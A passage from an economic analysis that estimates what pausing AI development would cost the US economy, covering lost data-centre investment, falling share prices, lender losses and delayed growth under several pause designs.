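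Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, makes the strongest claim, saying in IBTimes UK's *US Economy 'Would Be in a Recession' Without AI Data Centres* that "We'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers." He expects the build-out to average about 2.8% of GDP, more than railways at their peak. If all of that counted as American output and nothing replaced it, losing it would erase the 2.3% growth the IMF projects for 2026. After subtracting imports, the loss would be 1.4% of GDP using the Fed staff's import share, or 0.7% using Furman's. Either loss would seriously slow growth, but neither alone would shrink the economy over a year.

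### Pricing the US construction moratorium

Vicky Redwood, chief economic adviser at Capital Economics, calculated that a 10% annual fall in AI spending from current levels would take around 0.1% off GDP growth, CBS News reports. If the effect scales evenly, halving the spending would reduce growth by about 0.5 percentage points, and stopping it would reduce growth by about 1 point. Since "around 0.1" could mean anything from 0.05 to 0.15, the range for a full stop is about 0.5 to 1.5 points.

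The cost to the American economy may not be proportional to the size of the cut. Companies making a small cut can cancel orders for imported chips and finish their buildings, which costs America little. Stopping all investment would leave buildings unfinished and American builders without work. But the Federal Reserve would respond more forcefully to a big shock than to a small one.

Another way to make the estimate is to multiply the spending by the American share of it. In the Fed staff's neutral scenario, as summarised by 金融界, data-centre investment in the United States passes $880 billion a year by the end of 2027. This is a better starting point than the $1 trillion that Capital Economics expects the largest companies to spend, because that figure covers much besides American data centres. Amazon, for example, spends heavily on warehouses, and Soto and colleagues note that servers and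 networking gear made up only about a third of its property and equipment at the end of 2025.

The table shows the loss as a share of the $32.2 trillion economy, before any replacement spending.

| Method | Half the spending stops | All of it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Capital Economics' rule, scaled evenly | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| $880 billion, 25% American (Furman) | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| $880 billion, 50% American (Fed staff) | 0.7% | 1.4% |
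| $880 billion, 65% American (CCIA) | 0.9% | 1.8% |

The methods agree, which is reassuring, though they are not fully independent. A 10% cut in this year's $800 billion is 0.25% of GDP, so Redwood's figure of 0.1% implies that roughly 40% of the money stays in the country, which is between Furman's share and the Fed staff's.

The moratorium would fall between the table's two columns, because owners could still replace old chips in existing buildings. Its effect would grow over time. Construction would stop first, and it is the most domestic part of the spending but a small one. Data-centre construction ran at an annual rate of $68.3 billion in June, according to Mint. If 90% of that is domestic, as Furman assumes, losing it would cut GDP by about 0.2%. Orders for computers to fill new data centres would then fall away over the following quarters.

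Whether Fink was right would depend on how quickly they fell. At 2.3% a year, the economy grows by just under 0.6% a quarter. If the moratorium removed 1.4% of GDP evenly over four quarters, output would still grow slowly throughout. If the loss were spread over two quarters, output would fall by about 0.1% in each, which meets the rule of thumb for a recession. If it all came in one quarter, output would drop by 0.8%, an annual rate of about −3%. A loss of 1%, the Capital Economics figure, would not cause two falling quarters in any of these cases.

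Fink's forecast requires either a sudden stop or a larger loss per dollar. CCIA gets the larger loss by applying a second adjustment that roughly offsets its import correction, so each dollar of lost investment lowers GDP by about a dollar. On that basis, a full stop would lower GDP by 2.7% and the economy would shrink. Economists usually justify such an adjustment with a multiplier, in which laid-off builders spend less, so shops and restaurants lose income too. But the multiplier is weak when unemployment is near 4% and the central bank can cut interest rates. In Furman's model, the lost spending by builders and the central bank's response nearly cancel out. Spending 1.3% of GDP above trend, a quarter of it on American goods and services, raised GDP by about 0.3%.

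A direct loss of around 1% of GDP is therefore a reasonable middle estimate for the first year, with a plausible range of 0.5% to 1.8%. One percent is about $320 billion a year, or $940 per person. The two-year cost would be about $640 billion if nothing replaced the spending, but it would probably be lower because other investment would pick up in the second year and companies would build some of the postponed data centres after the moratorium ended. These figures exclude the effect of falling share prices, which could be just as large.

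Investment without a pause could also be lower than $880 billion, and a moratorium costs nothing for a building that would have stood idle waiting for power. Data centres wait years for grid connections, and delivery times for some gas turbines have risen from two years to more than five, according to 金融界. CCIA cites a Bloomberg report that almost half of the American data centres planned for 2026 face delays.

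### The company delay and the training cap

The company delay would stop almost no investment, because construction and research would continue. The chips would stay busy too, since for six months a company could run experiments or serve customers on the computers reserved for a large training run. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), the Fed staff paper behind 金融界's figures, explains that companies use data-centre capacity for research, training and running models, and that much research consists of small experimental training runs.

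Some firms might still cut their orders because they needed less compute right away. If the delay cut AI spending by 5% for six months, the loss under Capital Economics' rule would be about $8 billion, or 0.025% of a year's GDP, which would be too small to show up in the quarterly statistics.

The cost of the international training cap is harder to estimate, because the cap lasts two years and changes what new data centres are for. It would not prohibit construction, and companies that want more room to run existing models would keep building. Others are building for models that the cap would forbid, and the split between the two groups is a guess. If AI spending fell by 10%, the direct cost would be about 0.1% of GDP, or $32 billion a year. If it fell by half, because investors decided that today's models could not earn enough to justify the buildings, the cost would be 0.5% of GDP, or $160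 billion a year, which is half the cost of a full stop in construction.

Because the cap is international, chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would lose orders from every country at once. Both economies would lose much more, relative to their size, than the United States would.

### The jobs involved

Building a data centre employs many more people than running one. Meta estimates that its site in Richland Parish, Louisiana, will employ about 5,000 people during construction and 500 once it is finished. At one site in Texas, the figures are 1,500 and about 100, according to Salon. Jason Dedon, who leads an electricians' union branch in Baton Rouge, told Salon that a power plant would keep hundreds of electricians in work after it opened.

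Most building jobs at any one site would end within a few years anyway, which weakens the case that a moratorium destroys careers. But workers would still lose their current jobs sooner, and a national halt would also remove the projects they would have moved to next. It would interrupt the training of apprentices, which Dedon counts among the main benefits. Local losses could be severe where one site dominates a small town's economy.

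Nationally, the numbers are smaller. Furman estimates that the build-out alone had lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage point by the third quarter of 2026, or about 170,000 people in a labour force of roughly 170 million. That estimate subtracts the jobs the build-out prevented in other industries, so a sudden halt would put more people than that out of work at first.

### Whether a slower build-out would be steadier

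Jared Bernstein, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under President Biden, thinks some pauses would help the economy. In The National Memo's *Why A Moratorium On New Data Centers Makes Sense*, he argues that AI companies are spending far more than their likely revenue can justify. If investors lose patience all at once, the damage could be worse than after the dot-com bubble. If the government slowed construction now, revenue could have time to catch up. Bernstein grants that this would mean fewer local jobs, and he hopes the pauses would last less than a year, perhaps only six months.

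Prices give his argument some support. The build-out has driven up the cost of memory chips and other parts. Prices in a consumer category that includes video, audio and computing equipment rose by nearly 8% in the year to March 2026, after falling by about 3% a year over the previous three years, according to 金融界. Rising software prices also contributed. Slower building would ease the pressure on parts prices and leave other firms more room in their equipment budgets.

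Bernstein's argument fits a brief or partial slowdown much better than the two-year national moratorium. Companies that expect to resume in six months can keep their crews and suppliers, while a two-year halt would impose the abrupt stop he wants to avoid and might frighten investors into selling. The halt would cost less if the boom was about to end anyway. Suppose that half of the spending stays in the country, and that without a moratorium total spending would have been $880 billion in 2027 and $440 billion in 2028. Stopping all of it would then cost $660 billion of output over the two years, compared with $880 billion if the boom had continued at the 2027 level.

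## Add the effect of falling share prices and tighter credit

A pause could start to hurt the economy before anyone stops work, because share prices fall as soon as investors expect one. Households that own the shares then spend less, which economists call the wealth effect. Some companies that borrowed to build data centres may also default, and lenders that lose money on those loans lend less to everyone else.

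The wealth effect of falling share prices is easier to estimate than the effect of tighter credit. The estimate requires figures for how far share prices would fall and how much spending changes with each dollar lost.

### A model of a two-year pause

In May 2026 Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, published a model of how a pause would affect share prices. He built it partly out of concern for his own portfolio and partly to predict how strong political opposition to a pause would be. He expects to support a pause by the time one becomes politically feasible.

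In his scenario, governments decide in late 2027 that AI is slightly more dangerous than nuclear weapons. For two years from the start of 2028, an international agency limits the development of AI beyond roughly the level of the best AI released in 2026. Spending on training falls by 90%, and progress in AI capabilities slows to a fifth of its former speed. Some of the spare compute goes to running existing models, because running them becomes cheaper. After the pause, training resumes under regulation that halves the pace of progress.

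McCluskey measures the loss against a very optimistic no-pause path, in which GDP growth rises gradually to 30% a year by 2040. He describes this path as closer to what markets would predict in 2028 than to his own forecast. He also assumes that investors are mostly rational but would briefly overreact, and that shares were not in a bubble beforehand.

In the median case, the S&P 500 index of large American companies falls by 27.8% at once and is still down 17.6% a year later. Companies that develop frontier models lose 69% of their value, chipmakers 56% and hyperscalers 34%. Companies outside AI lose 12% at first but recover nearly all of it within a year, helped by lower interest rates. McCluskey expects rates of about 7% in 2029 with a pause and 11% without one, because AI companies in an unrestricted boom would compete with everyone else for capital.

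The table shows how the immediate fall in the S&P 500 changes with how much of the economy's growth McCluskey assumes comes from AI and how much of AI's near-term value McCluskey assumes requires new training runs.

| AI's role in growth | Little value needs new training | About half does | Most does |
|---|---|---|---|
| One technology among several | −18.9% | −22.5% | −25.0% |
| Middle case | −22.2% | −27.8% | −31.2% |
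| Main source of growth | −24.6% | −31.8% | −35.9% |

This range understates the uncertainty because every cell assumes the same no-pause path. The model also outputs an "implied" loss of $839.5 trillion for AI companies, more than eleven times the modelled value of the entire index. The 27.8% must therefore depend on assumptions about how much of that future value investors would pay for in advance. McCluskey calls some of his assumptions fairly arbitrary.

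### Why expected growth matters more than duration

In McCluskey's model, share prices fall by 27.5% for a one-year pause, 27.8% for two years and 29.6% for four. The length of the pause makes little difference because a share is a claim on all of a company's future profits, and most of its value comes from profits many years ahead.

A share that will pay $1 next year, with payments growing by 4% a year, is worth $25 to investors who want an 8% return. The standard formula divides the first payment by the difference between the two rates, which gives $1 ÷ (0.08 − 0.04). If the company skipped only next year's payment, the share would lose about 93 cents, less than 4% of its value. If every payment came a year late, it would lose about 7%. But if investors came to expect growth of 3% instead of 4%, the price would fall by 20%, to $20.

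Lost revenue follows the same pattern in McCluskey's model. AI companies lose about $1.8 trillion of revenue during the two-year pause, less than 2% of the $112 trillion present value of all revenue lost by 2040. Nearly all the rest is lost after the pause ends, because revenue never catches up and regulation keeps progress slow. By 2040 AI revenue is $26 trillion a year instead of $201 trillion.

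So the 27.5% fall is for a one-year pause followed by a decade of regulation, and doesn't apply to a pause that ends on a fixed date with no restrictions afterwards. McCluskey's estimate depends on how strict the later rules are. The S&P 500 falls by 24.5% under weak regulation, which allows three-quarters of normal progress, and by 30.3% under aggressive regulation, which allows less than a third.

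If investors suspect that a two-year pause will become permanent, share prices will fall as much as they would in a permanent pause. Clear terms for ending a pause therefore protect share prices as well as construction plans.

The loss in share value also depends on how much growth investors expect before a pause, and in 2026 they did not seem to expect anything like McCluskey's boom. The yield on ten-year US government bonds was about 5% in mid-September, and it would be much higher if bond buyers thought interest rates were heading for 11% by 2029. McCluskey's figures assume that AI surprises markets in 2027. A pause that began before such a surprise would destroy less share value, because share prices would reflect less of the boom.

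### From share prices to household spending

McCluskey's median fall in share prices would reduce the value of American companies by $20 trillion. That is more than half of a year's GDP, but only the resulting cut in spending lowers GDP directly.

Economists usually estimate the wealth effect at a few cents of annual spending for each dollar of wealth. If the effect is three cents and foreigners own a fifth of American shares, American households would lose $16 trillion and cut their spending by $480 billion a year, or 1.5% of GDP. If Americans owned all the shares, the cut would be $600 billion, or 1.9%.

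Both assumptions are uncertain, and in McCluskey's model some of the loss reverses within a year. The table holds the foreign share at one fifth and varies the rest.

| Spending cut per dollar lost | Immediate loss of $20.0 trillion | Loss after one year, $12.7 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | $320 billion (1.0% of GDP) | $203 billion (0.6%) |
| 3 cents | $480 billion (1.5%) | $305 billion (0.9%) |
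| 5 cents | $800 billion (2.5%) | $508 billion (1.6%) |

At three cents, the first-year loss would be between the two columns, at about 1.2% of GDP. The true figure is probably a little lower, because some of the cancelled purchases would be imports and the economy will be larger in 2028 than the $32.2 trillion used here. Share ownership is also concentrated among rich households, which tend to change their spending less when their wealth changes. Many people hold shares only through a pension and may not react for years.

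For pauses that begin sooner, a simpler rule is enough. Under the same assumptions, each 10% fall in American shares would cut household spending by about $160 billion a year, or 0.5% of GDP. This rule uses a value of roughly $68 trillion for the S&P 500 in September 2026. NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk* reports that the index has gained nearly $33 trillion in value, and 93% in price, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, which implies that total.

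### What markets did after Amodei's essay

McCluskey saw "a very real chance" that a debate over a pause would affect AI shares within a year, and it did so after four months. Amodei published his call for slower development on Saturday 12 September, and Altman and Musk quickly backed it.

Chipmakers fell hardest when markets opened on Monday. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, reported that an index of semiconductor companies was down almost 6% that morning. By the close, Nvidia had lost 3.4% and SoftBank, a Japanese company with a large stake in OpenAI, had lost 10.7%, according to Choe (2026) in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*. South Korea's main index, which two memory-chip makers influence most, fell by 3.3%. Shares in companies that supply data centres with power also fell. GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines, was down 8% in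 the morning (ETV Bharat, *AI Stocks Drop On Calls For A Global Slowdown*, 2026).

But the S&P 500 fell by only 0.5%, and more of its companies rose than fell. Software companies that investors had expected AI to displace did especially well, with Autodesk up 7.8% and Intuit up 5.5%.

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each gained between 1% and 2% that morning, contrary to McCluskey's prediction for hyperscalers, although Amazon fell. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that these companies would stop building data centres if AI progress slowed and "just digest what they have". Their revenue could keep rising as their spending fell. Luria compared this to Amazon's cutback in warehouse building after the pandemic, when its cash flow surged. McCluskey predicts that hyperscalers would lose a third of their value because he looks further ahead, to revenue that would never arrive,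 while Luria is describing the next few years. Both could be right, but Luria's argument makes an immediate crash in hyperscaler shares less likely.

Talk of a pause cannot explain all of that day's market moves. Oil rose to nearly $110 a barrel after attacks on Saudi energy infrastructure, and the ten-year bond yield briefly passed 5%. Traders put the chance of a Federal Reserve rate rise that Wednesday at about 90%, according to The Business Times' *US stocks*. SoftBank had a separate problem, because Altman had just said that OpenAI would probably not go public until 2027. Choe thinks that delay would postpone a potential "gusher of cash" for early investors.

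Even if the essay caused the whole 0.5% fall, the wealth lost would have been about $330 billion, enough to cut household spending by roughly $8 billion a year. The fall is a poor measure of what a real pause would cost, because most investors didn't expect one. Luria noted that no company had announced a halt to training and said, "Until they say that, they're not actually slowing down." If investors had believed McCluskey's median estimate, a 0.5% fall would mean they thought such a pause had become less than two percentage points more likely. The same fall could also mean that they were almost certain of a pause but expected it to cost very little.

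The larger falls in share prices later that autumn had causes other than a pause. Dir.bg's *ОИСР* (2026), a Bulgarian report that draws on the BBC, lists doubts about circular financing (AI companies funding one another's purchases), capital spending, how well AI products work and the position of Nvidia's chief executive. Shares fell again on 4 December after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its own revenue targets. Chip shares had also been weak since June, and in September NDTV reported that they were 19% below their peak, after doubling earlier in the year. Using the autumn's total losses to estimate the effect of a pause would therefore give a figure that is far too high.

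### Losses to lenders

Hyperscalers used to pay for data centres out of profits, but their plans now require more cash than they have, so they are borrowing. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that these companies were on course to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank of England calculates that the wider AI sector borrows more than most governments do.

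Much of the risk lies in commitments that do not appear as ordinary debt. A hyperscaler may promise to rent a building for years, or guarantee the loan of the separate company that owns it. Hyperscalers owe more than $4 trillion when such commitments are included, according to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks*. The Bank of England warned that these arrangements could be strained if companies lowered their expectations of AI revenue. A long pause might well lower those expectations.

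Suppose a developer borrows to build a data centre and plans to replace that loan with a cheaper one when a tenant moves in. A pause leaves the tenant with no use for the space, or leaves the building half finished. Nobody will offer the cheaper loan, so the developer defaults.

The lender's losses can then spread to borrowers with no connection to AI. Suppose a bank has $100 of loans and must fund a tenth of them with its owners' money, which is $10. If it loses $2 on data centres, it has $98 of loans and $8 of its owners' money. Unless it can raise more, it must cut its lending to $80, which takes $18 of credit away from other customers, such as a housebuilder or a hospital.

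Circular financing can make this worse. If a chipmaker guarantees the debts of a company that buys its chips and that company fails, the chipmaker loses both a customer and the money it guaranteed. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) warned in December, in a passage quoted by Common Dreams, that sharp falls in the value of AI assets could lead to "refinancing stress and default". The damage could then reach private credit funds and banks. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) similarly warns about financing that is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

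However, Furman expects interest rates to fall when AI investment falls, which would help some borrowers. The Bank of England thinks AI companies' demand for capital may be raising rates around the world, so rates could fall in other countries too. Risky companies and anyone with ties to data centres would still pay more to borrow.

A partial test came in November, when companies on the Nasdaq exchange lost more than $4 trillion in market value in a single week before recovering part of it, according to the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal. Some hedge funds sold assets to reduce their borrowing, which made the swings larger. The Bank of England found that the effects on other markets were limited, but said a more severe shock could force investors to sell other assets, including government bonds, to cover their losses.

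The OECD simulated a combination of persistently high energy prices, a further fall in share prices and higher risk premiums (the extra return that investors demand on risky assets). Together, these cut world growth by 0.7 percentage points in 2027 and 0.6 points in 2028. The Business Times' *OECD lifts global growth forecasts as economy weathers energy shock* (2026) gives the OECD's baseline as 3.3% in both years, so growth would slow to 2.6% and then 2.7%. By the end of 2028, the world economy would be about 1.3% smaller than in the baseline.

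Stefano Scarpetta, the OECD's chief economist, called this a "doom and gloom scenario" and said it was not a prediction for the next year. NDTV Profit's *OECD Nudges Up 2026 Global Growth To 2.9% On AI Surge* (2026) reports that the OECD had published the same 0.7-point figure in September for a different combination of shocks, which included severe weather linked to El Niño. The figure combines an AI crash with other shocks, including the war in the Gulf, so quoting it as the cost of a pause would wrongly attribute the war's effects to the pause. However, a strict pause might cause share prices to fall further than the OECD simulated.

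### Adding these losses to the three example pauses

As a rule, a 10% fall in American share prices cuts spending by 0.5% of GDP. This gives a rough estimate of the loss to add to the investment losses calculated earlier.

For the company delay, a fall in share prices of 0.5% to 2% is reasonable. The lower figure matches the fall on 14 September, and the higher one allows for a larger fall if investors believe an actual announcement.

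The training cap resembles McCluskey's scenario, but it begins sooner and no regulation follows it. His median fall of about 28% is therefore near the top of the range. The bottom, 10%, is a guess at how far share prices would fall if investors expected less from future models and trusted the cap to end on schedule.

The construction moratorium would hit chipmakers hardest. They make up about 11% of the market in McCluskey's model. If they lost half their value and other share prices stayed the same, the market would fall by 5% to 6%. If hyperscalers also lost 30%, the market would fall by about 15%. Hyperscalers might lose much less, since a ban on new data centres makes existing ones scarcer and more valuable.

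| Pause | Assumed fall in US shares | Yearly cut in household spending | Yearly loss of investment, from the previous section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company delay | 0.5% to 2% | $8 billion to $33 billion (up to 0.1% of GDP) | About 0.025% of GDP |
| International training cap | 10% to 28% | $160 billion to $460 billion (0.5% to 1.4%) | 0.1% to 0.5% |
| US construction moratorium | 5% to 15% | $80 billion to $245 billion (0.25% to 0.8%) | 0.5% to 1.8% |

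The training cap would cost more through falling share prices than through lost construction, while the reverse is probably true of the moratorium. The table leaves out credit losses, which would add to these costs. They would probably be greatest under the moratorium, because half-finished buildings earn no rent and would be hard for lenders to sell. The table also leaves out any response from the Federal Reserve. Lower interest rates would support both share prices and spending, so the net losses should be smaller.

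Adding the effects of falling share prices and tighter credit makes Fink's recession forecast more plausible. A direct loss of 1% of GDP would not cause two quarters of falling output, but a combined loss of 1.3% to 1.8% would if it all arrived within six months. The main reason to doubt that timing is that households usually take longer to adjust their spending.

### Whether the shares would fall anyway

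If AI shares are already too expensive, supporters of a pause can argue that a crash would happen anyway and a pause would only bring it forward. Warnings of a crash predate the September debate. *European Central Bank Warns That AI Crash Is Looming* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that researchers at the bank warned in August of a crash in AI investment. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote that month that the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 index could fall by as much as 50% if AI spending did not pay off. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reports that in November the Bank still considered share prices "stretched" on some measures, even after several major indices had dropped by 4% to 6% in three months.

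Shares look cheap by other measures, but those measures depend on profits that come largely from the AI boom. In mid-September the S&P 500 cost 19 times its companies' expected yearly profits, its lowest multiple since April 2025. Nvidia cost 16 times its expected profits, about half its four-year average. NDTV reports that 19 companies with ties to AI have produced more than half of the growth in S&P 500 profits since 2022. If hyperscalers spend less, chipmakers earn less, and shares that look cheap now could prove expensive.

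Overvaluation would reduce the cost of a pause without removing it. Suppose the market stands at 100 but will drop to 80 when investors realise that AI will earn less than they hoped. A pause that takes 27.8% off the true value of 80 would leave the market at about 58. Of that 42-point fall, 20 points would have happened anyway and the pause would cause the other 22. Those 22 points would cut household spending by about 1.1% of GDP a year, compared with 1.4% if shares had been fairly priced. McCluskey's assumption that there is no bubble therefore makes less difference than it seems to, unless investors are so wrong about AI that a pause would prevent little future growth.

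The argument about timing also leaves out how the damage from a crash would depend on when it came. World Journal reports that hyperscalers' bond issues more than doubled in 2026 and that the Bank of England expects financing needs to rise again in 2027, so if a crash is inevitable, an earlier one would leave lenders with fewer bad loans. But a crash in 2027 would come when energy prices are high, government debts are large and inflation gives central banks less freedom to cut interest rates. The OECD expects the major central banks to go on raising rates in the coming months, according to Al Bayan's *منظمة التعاون الاقتصادي* (2026). They could respond to a crash by cancelling those increases, but cutting rates would be harder if oil were still pushing prices up.

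## Estimate the growth that would be delayed or lost

A pause would hurt the economy within months as investment and share prices fell. The loss of growth from better AI would build more slowly, and forecasts of how much AI will eventually add to the economy differ by a factor of more than 40.

### A delayed gain and a permanent loss

Suppose AI gradually makes an economy 10% larger than it would otherwise have been and then adds nothing more. If a pause postpones the whole process by a year, the economy still ends up 10% larger. People lose one year of the extra output, which is worth a tenth of a year's GDP. In general:

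loss ≈ D × A × Y

Here D is the delay in years, A is the fraction by which AI eventually raises GDP, and Y is one year's GDP.

The total loss is the same whether AI's contribution takes five years or fifty to rise from zero and level off at A. On a graph of that contribution over time, a pause of D years moves the whole curve D years to the right. The two curves are then D years apart at every height up to A, so the area between them, which is the total loss, is D × A.

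The formula leaves out ordinary growth, which makes later losses larger, and discounting, which gives less weight to later losses. With growth of 2% a year and a discount rate of 4%, a loss ten years away counts for about 18% less than the formula gives.

The estimate changes if AI raises the growth rate permanently. Suppose it lifts annual growth from 2% to 2.5%. A one-year delay would then leave GDP about 0.5% lower in every later year, because the economy never makes up the missing year of faster growth. At today's GDP that is $161 billion a year, or $1.6 trillion after ten years and $4.8 trillion after thirty. The total keeps growing, so any quoted figure needs a time period.

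A pause can also cause a permanent loss if later rules keep AI below the level it would have reached. In McCluskey's model of share prices, regulation after the pause accounted for most of the lost revenue. Some losses are permanent even if the economy recovers completely, such as the deaths of people who would have been saved by a cure if the pause had not delayed it.

The philosopher Toby Ord considered the opposite case, in which all progress comes a year sooner, in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress*. Humanity skips a year at today's standard of living and reaches every later standard a year earlier. If an outside event ends humanity on a fixed date, people gain an extra year at the highest standard. If the end depends on humanity's own progress, it also comes a year sooner, and people lose a year. The delay formula assumes a fixed end date, which suits an estimate for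 people alive now because a pause would not lengthen their lives.

### One year's delay in three scenarios

Values for A are available from a model that the Anthropic Institute, a research body within Anthropic, published in September 2026. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) divides the economy into tasks, lets AI speed up or take over a growing share of the cognitive ones, and compares GDP in 2030 with GDP in the same economy without AI. The paper gives no probabilities for its scenarios. The table treats each 2030 figure as the final level so that the formula applies.

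| Scenario | GDP above the no-AI path in 2030 | Growth in the year to 2030 | Cost of delaying all of it by one year | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% | 2.4% | $515 billion | $1,500 |
| Substantial | 8.3% | 5.4% | $2.7 trillion | $7,800 |
| Extreme | 32.4% | 15.4% | $10.4 trillion | $30,400 |

The costs in the table are totals for the whole delay, based on today's GDP of $32.2 trillion. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* puts 2030 GDP at $34.1 trillion in the modest scenario, and Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns* (2026) gives $36.3 trillion and $44.4 trillion for the other two. All three scenarios imply a 2030 economy of about $33.5 trillion without AI, so the table's costs are about 4% too low for that year.

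A much larger problem is that the economy in the extreme scenario is still growing by 15.4% a year when the model stops, so the final gain would probably be far above 32.4%, and so would the cost of a delay. At the start of 2030, an economy delayed by one year would be about 16% above the no-AI path instead of 32%.

Anthropic sells AI, so it has a reason to favour large estimates. But its modest scenario is close to the estimates of well-known sceptics, and Korinek and colleagues say the muted effects on jobs so far are consistent with either that scenario or the start of a far bigger change. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults and ran the answers through the model. The median respondent's answers implied GDP 8.6% above the no-AI path in 2030, and the middle half of respondents' answers implied gains of 3% to 19%.

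### The share that needs new models

A training pause would delay only part of A, because people would keep adopting existing models. In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Guthmann (2026) lists what could still improve while frontier training was paused, including small adjustments to existing models, the software around them, company workflows, and the efficiency of data centres. Guthmann asked how much growth would be lost in that case but had not seen a good analysis.

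The Anthropic Institute's figures allow a rough estimate. In the model, the gain from AI depends on the product of three quantities: the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, the share of those tasks on which people use it, and the productivity gain each time they do. A training pause lets use keep spreading but holds back some of the growth in the other two.

In the substantial scenario, the affected share rises from 14% in mid-2026 to 30% in 2030, use rises from 10% to 40%, and the gain per task rises from 0.35 to 0.45 on a logarithmic scale (from about 42% to 57% more output per hour). The product of the three rises from 0.0049 to 0.054. If only use grew, the product would reach 0.0196, about 36% of that, so by this calculation better models account for the other 64% of the 2030 gain. The same calculation gives 30% for the modest scenario and 84% for the extreme one.

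Those shares may be too high. The 14% figure comes from what people used Claude for in late 2025, and existing models can do more than people have asked of them. Korinek and colleagues chose their 2030 figures for affected tasks from the range that Eloundou and colleagues had earlier rated feasible for language models. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, describe those ratings as estimates of what GPT-4 could do with suitable software around it. If today's models can do all of those tasks, new models are needed only to increase the gain per task, and the shares fall to zero, 22% and 44% in the three scenarios.

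A separate Anthropic estimate, reported by TIME, also suggests that existing models could still raise growth. If the whole economy adopted them within ten years, they could add 1.8 percentage points to annual growth in American labour productivity, doubling its average rate since 2019. Output would then be almost 20% larger after a decade than it would otherwise be. The estimate is probably too optimistic, because a later paper by Korinek and colleagues starts from a gain per task only about a quarter as large as the one Anthropic's researchers estimated from conversations with Claude.

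Anton Korinek told Michigan Public in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that even amazing AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it. Use at work is still limited. In late 2025, 18% of American firms used AI, though these firms employed 32% of workers. Korinek and colleagues put actual use lower, at 10% of the tasks AI affects, because firms that have adopted AI use it for only some of their work. Since AI affects 14% of the economy's tasks, their estimate implies that it helped with about 1.4% of all tasks in mid-2026.

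Officials at international organisations see the same gap. Scarpetta of the OECD told Reuters in October that there was "a large gap between exposure and actual use" and that businesses made little use of AI in their core work, Financial Express reported. The IMF's Era Dabla-Norris said evidence of higher productivity across whole economies was much weaker than the scale of investment might suggest.

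*Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), an IMF note on a workshop of economists and AI experts, lists the obstacles to adopting AI as uncertain regulation, the cost of compliance, habits inside organisations and lack of trust. The price of using some frontier models had fallen by more than 99%, so expense was not the main barrier. If slow-moving organisations are holding AI back, a pause in training would cost the economy little, because they would have been slow to adopt better models too.

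However, some of those obstacles might shrink as models improve. Barhoumi and colleagues count managers' worries about reliability among them, and a firm that rejects today's models for making too many mistakes might accept the next generation. In that case, wider use also depends on new models, and the share that a pause would delay could exceed 64% even in the substantial scenario. I think a share between a third and two-thirds is most likely in that scenario, but no study has measured it.

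### What other forecasters expect

Other forecasts of AI's effect on growth cover a similar range. According to Financial Express, the IMF estimates that AI could add up to 0.5 percentage points a year to world growth over the medium term, and the OECD estimates 0.4 to 1.2 points a year of extra productivity growth in its member countries. Cunningham (2025) collected published forecasts, including two from 2023 of 1.5 points a year by Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani at Goldman Sachs and 2.8 points by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. At the low end, Karger and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects about 0.07 points a year, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, which projects GDP only 1.5% higher by 2035.

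The table applies each yearly gain to the American economy for ten years, with no further gains after that. This is a simplification because some of the forecasts cover the world or measure productivity instead of GDP.

| Forecast | Extra growth per year | Level after ten years | Cost of delaying all of it by one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points | 0.7% | $225 billion |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | not a yearly rate | 1.5% by 2035 | $480 billion |
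| IMF | up to 0.5 points | up to 5% | up to $1.6 trillion |
| OECD | 0.4 to 1.2 points | 4% to 12% | $1.3 trillion to $3.9 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5 points | 15% | $4.8 trillion |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 2.8 points | 28% | $9.0 trillion |

Karger and colleagues come closest to isolating the value of better models, because they asked people to forecast growth at different levels of AI capability. They surveyed economists, employees of AI companies and policy researchers, the public, and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The median economist expected growth of 2.5% a year for 2025 to 2029, against a typical official forecast of about 2%. In a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median forecast was 3.3% among economists and 3.7% among both AI experts and superforecasters.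 By the late 2040s, the medians ranged from 3.5% among economists to 5.3% among AI experts.

If AI progresses rapidly, economists expect annual growth to be about 0.8 percentage points higher than in their overall forecast. Losing one year of that extra growth would leave GDP 0.8% lower, or about $260 billion a year, until the economy caught up. This understates the difference between fast progress and none, because the overall forecast already includes some chance of rapid progress.

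Economists said they were cautious mainly because electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise measured productivity. They may be wrong about AI, and their ranges widened when they considered the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement about AI's economic effects remained when forecasters assumed the same capabilities. This is evidence against Cunningham's earlier argument that people disagree about those effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Better predictions of what the next models can do would therefore not settle how much a pause would cost.

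Most of the growth that a training pause would delay would come after 2027, so short-term forecasts include little of it. In October the IMF expected the American economy to grow by 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026).

### What happened when Italy blocked ChatGPT

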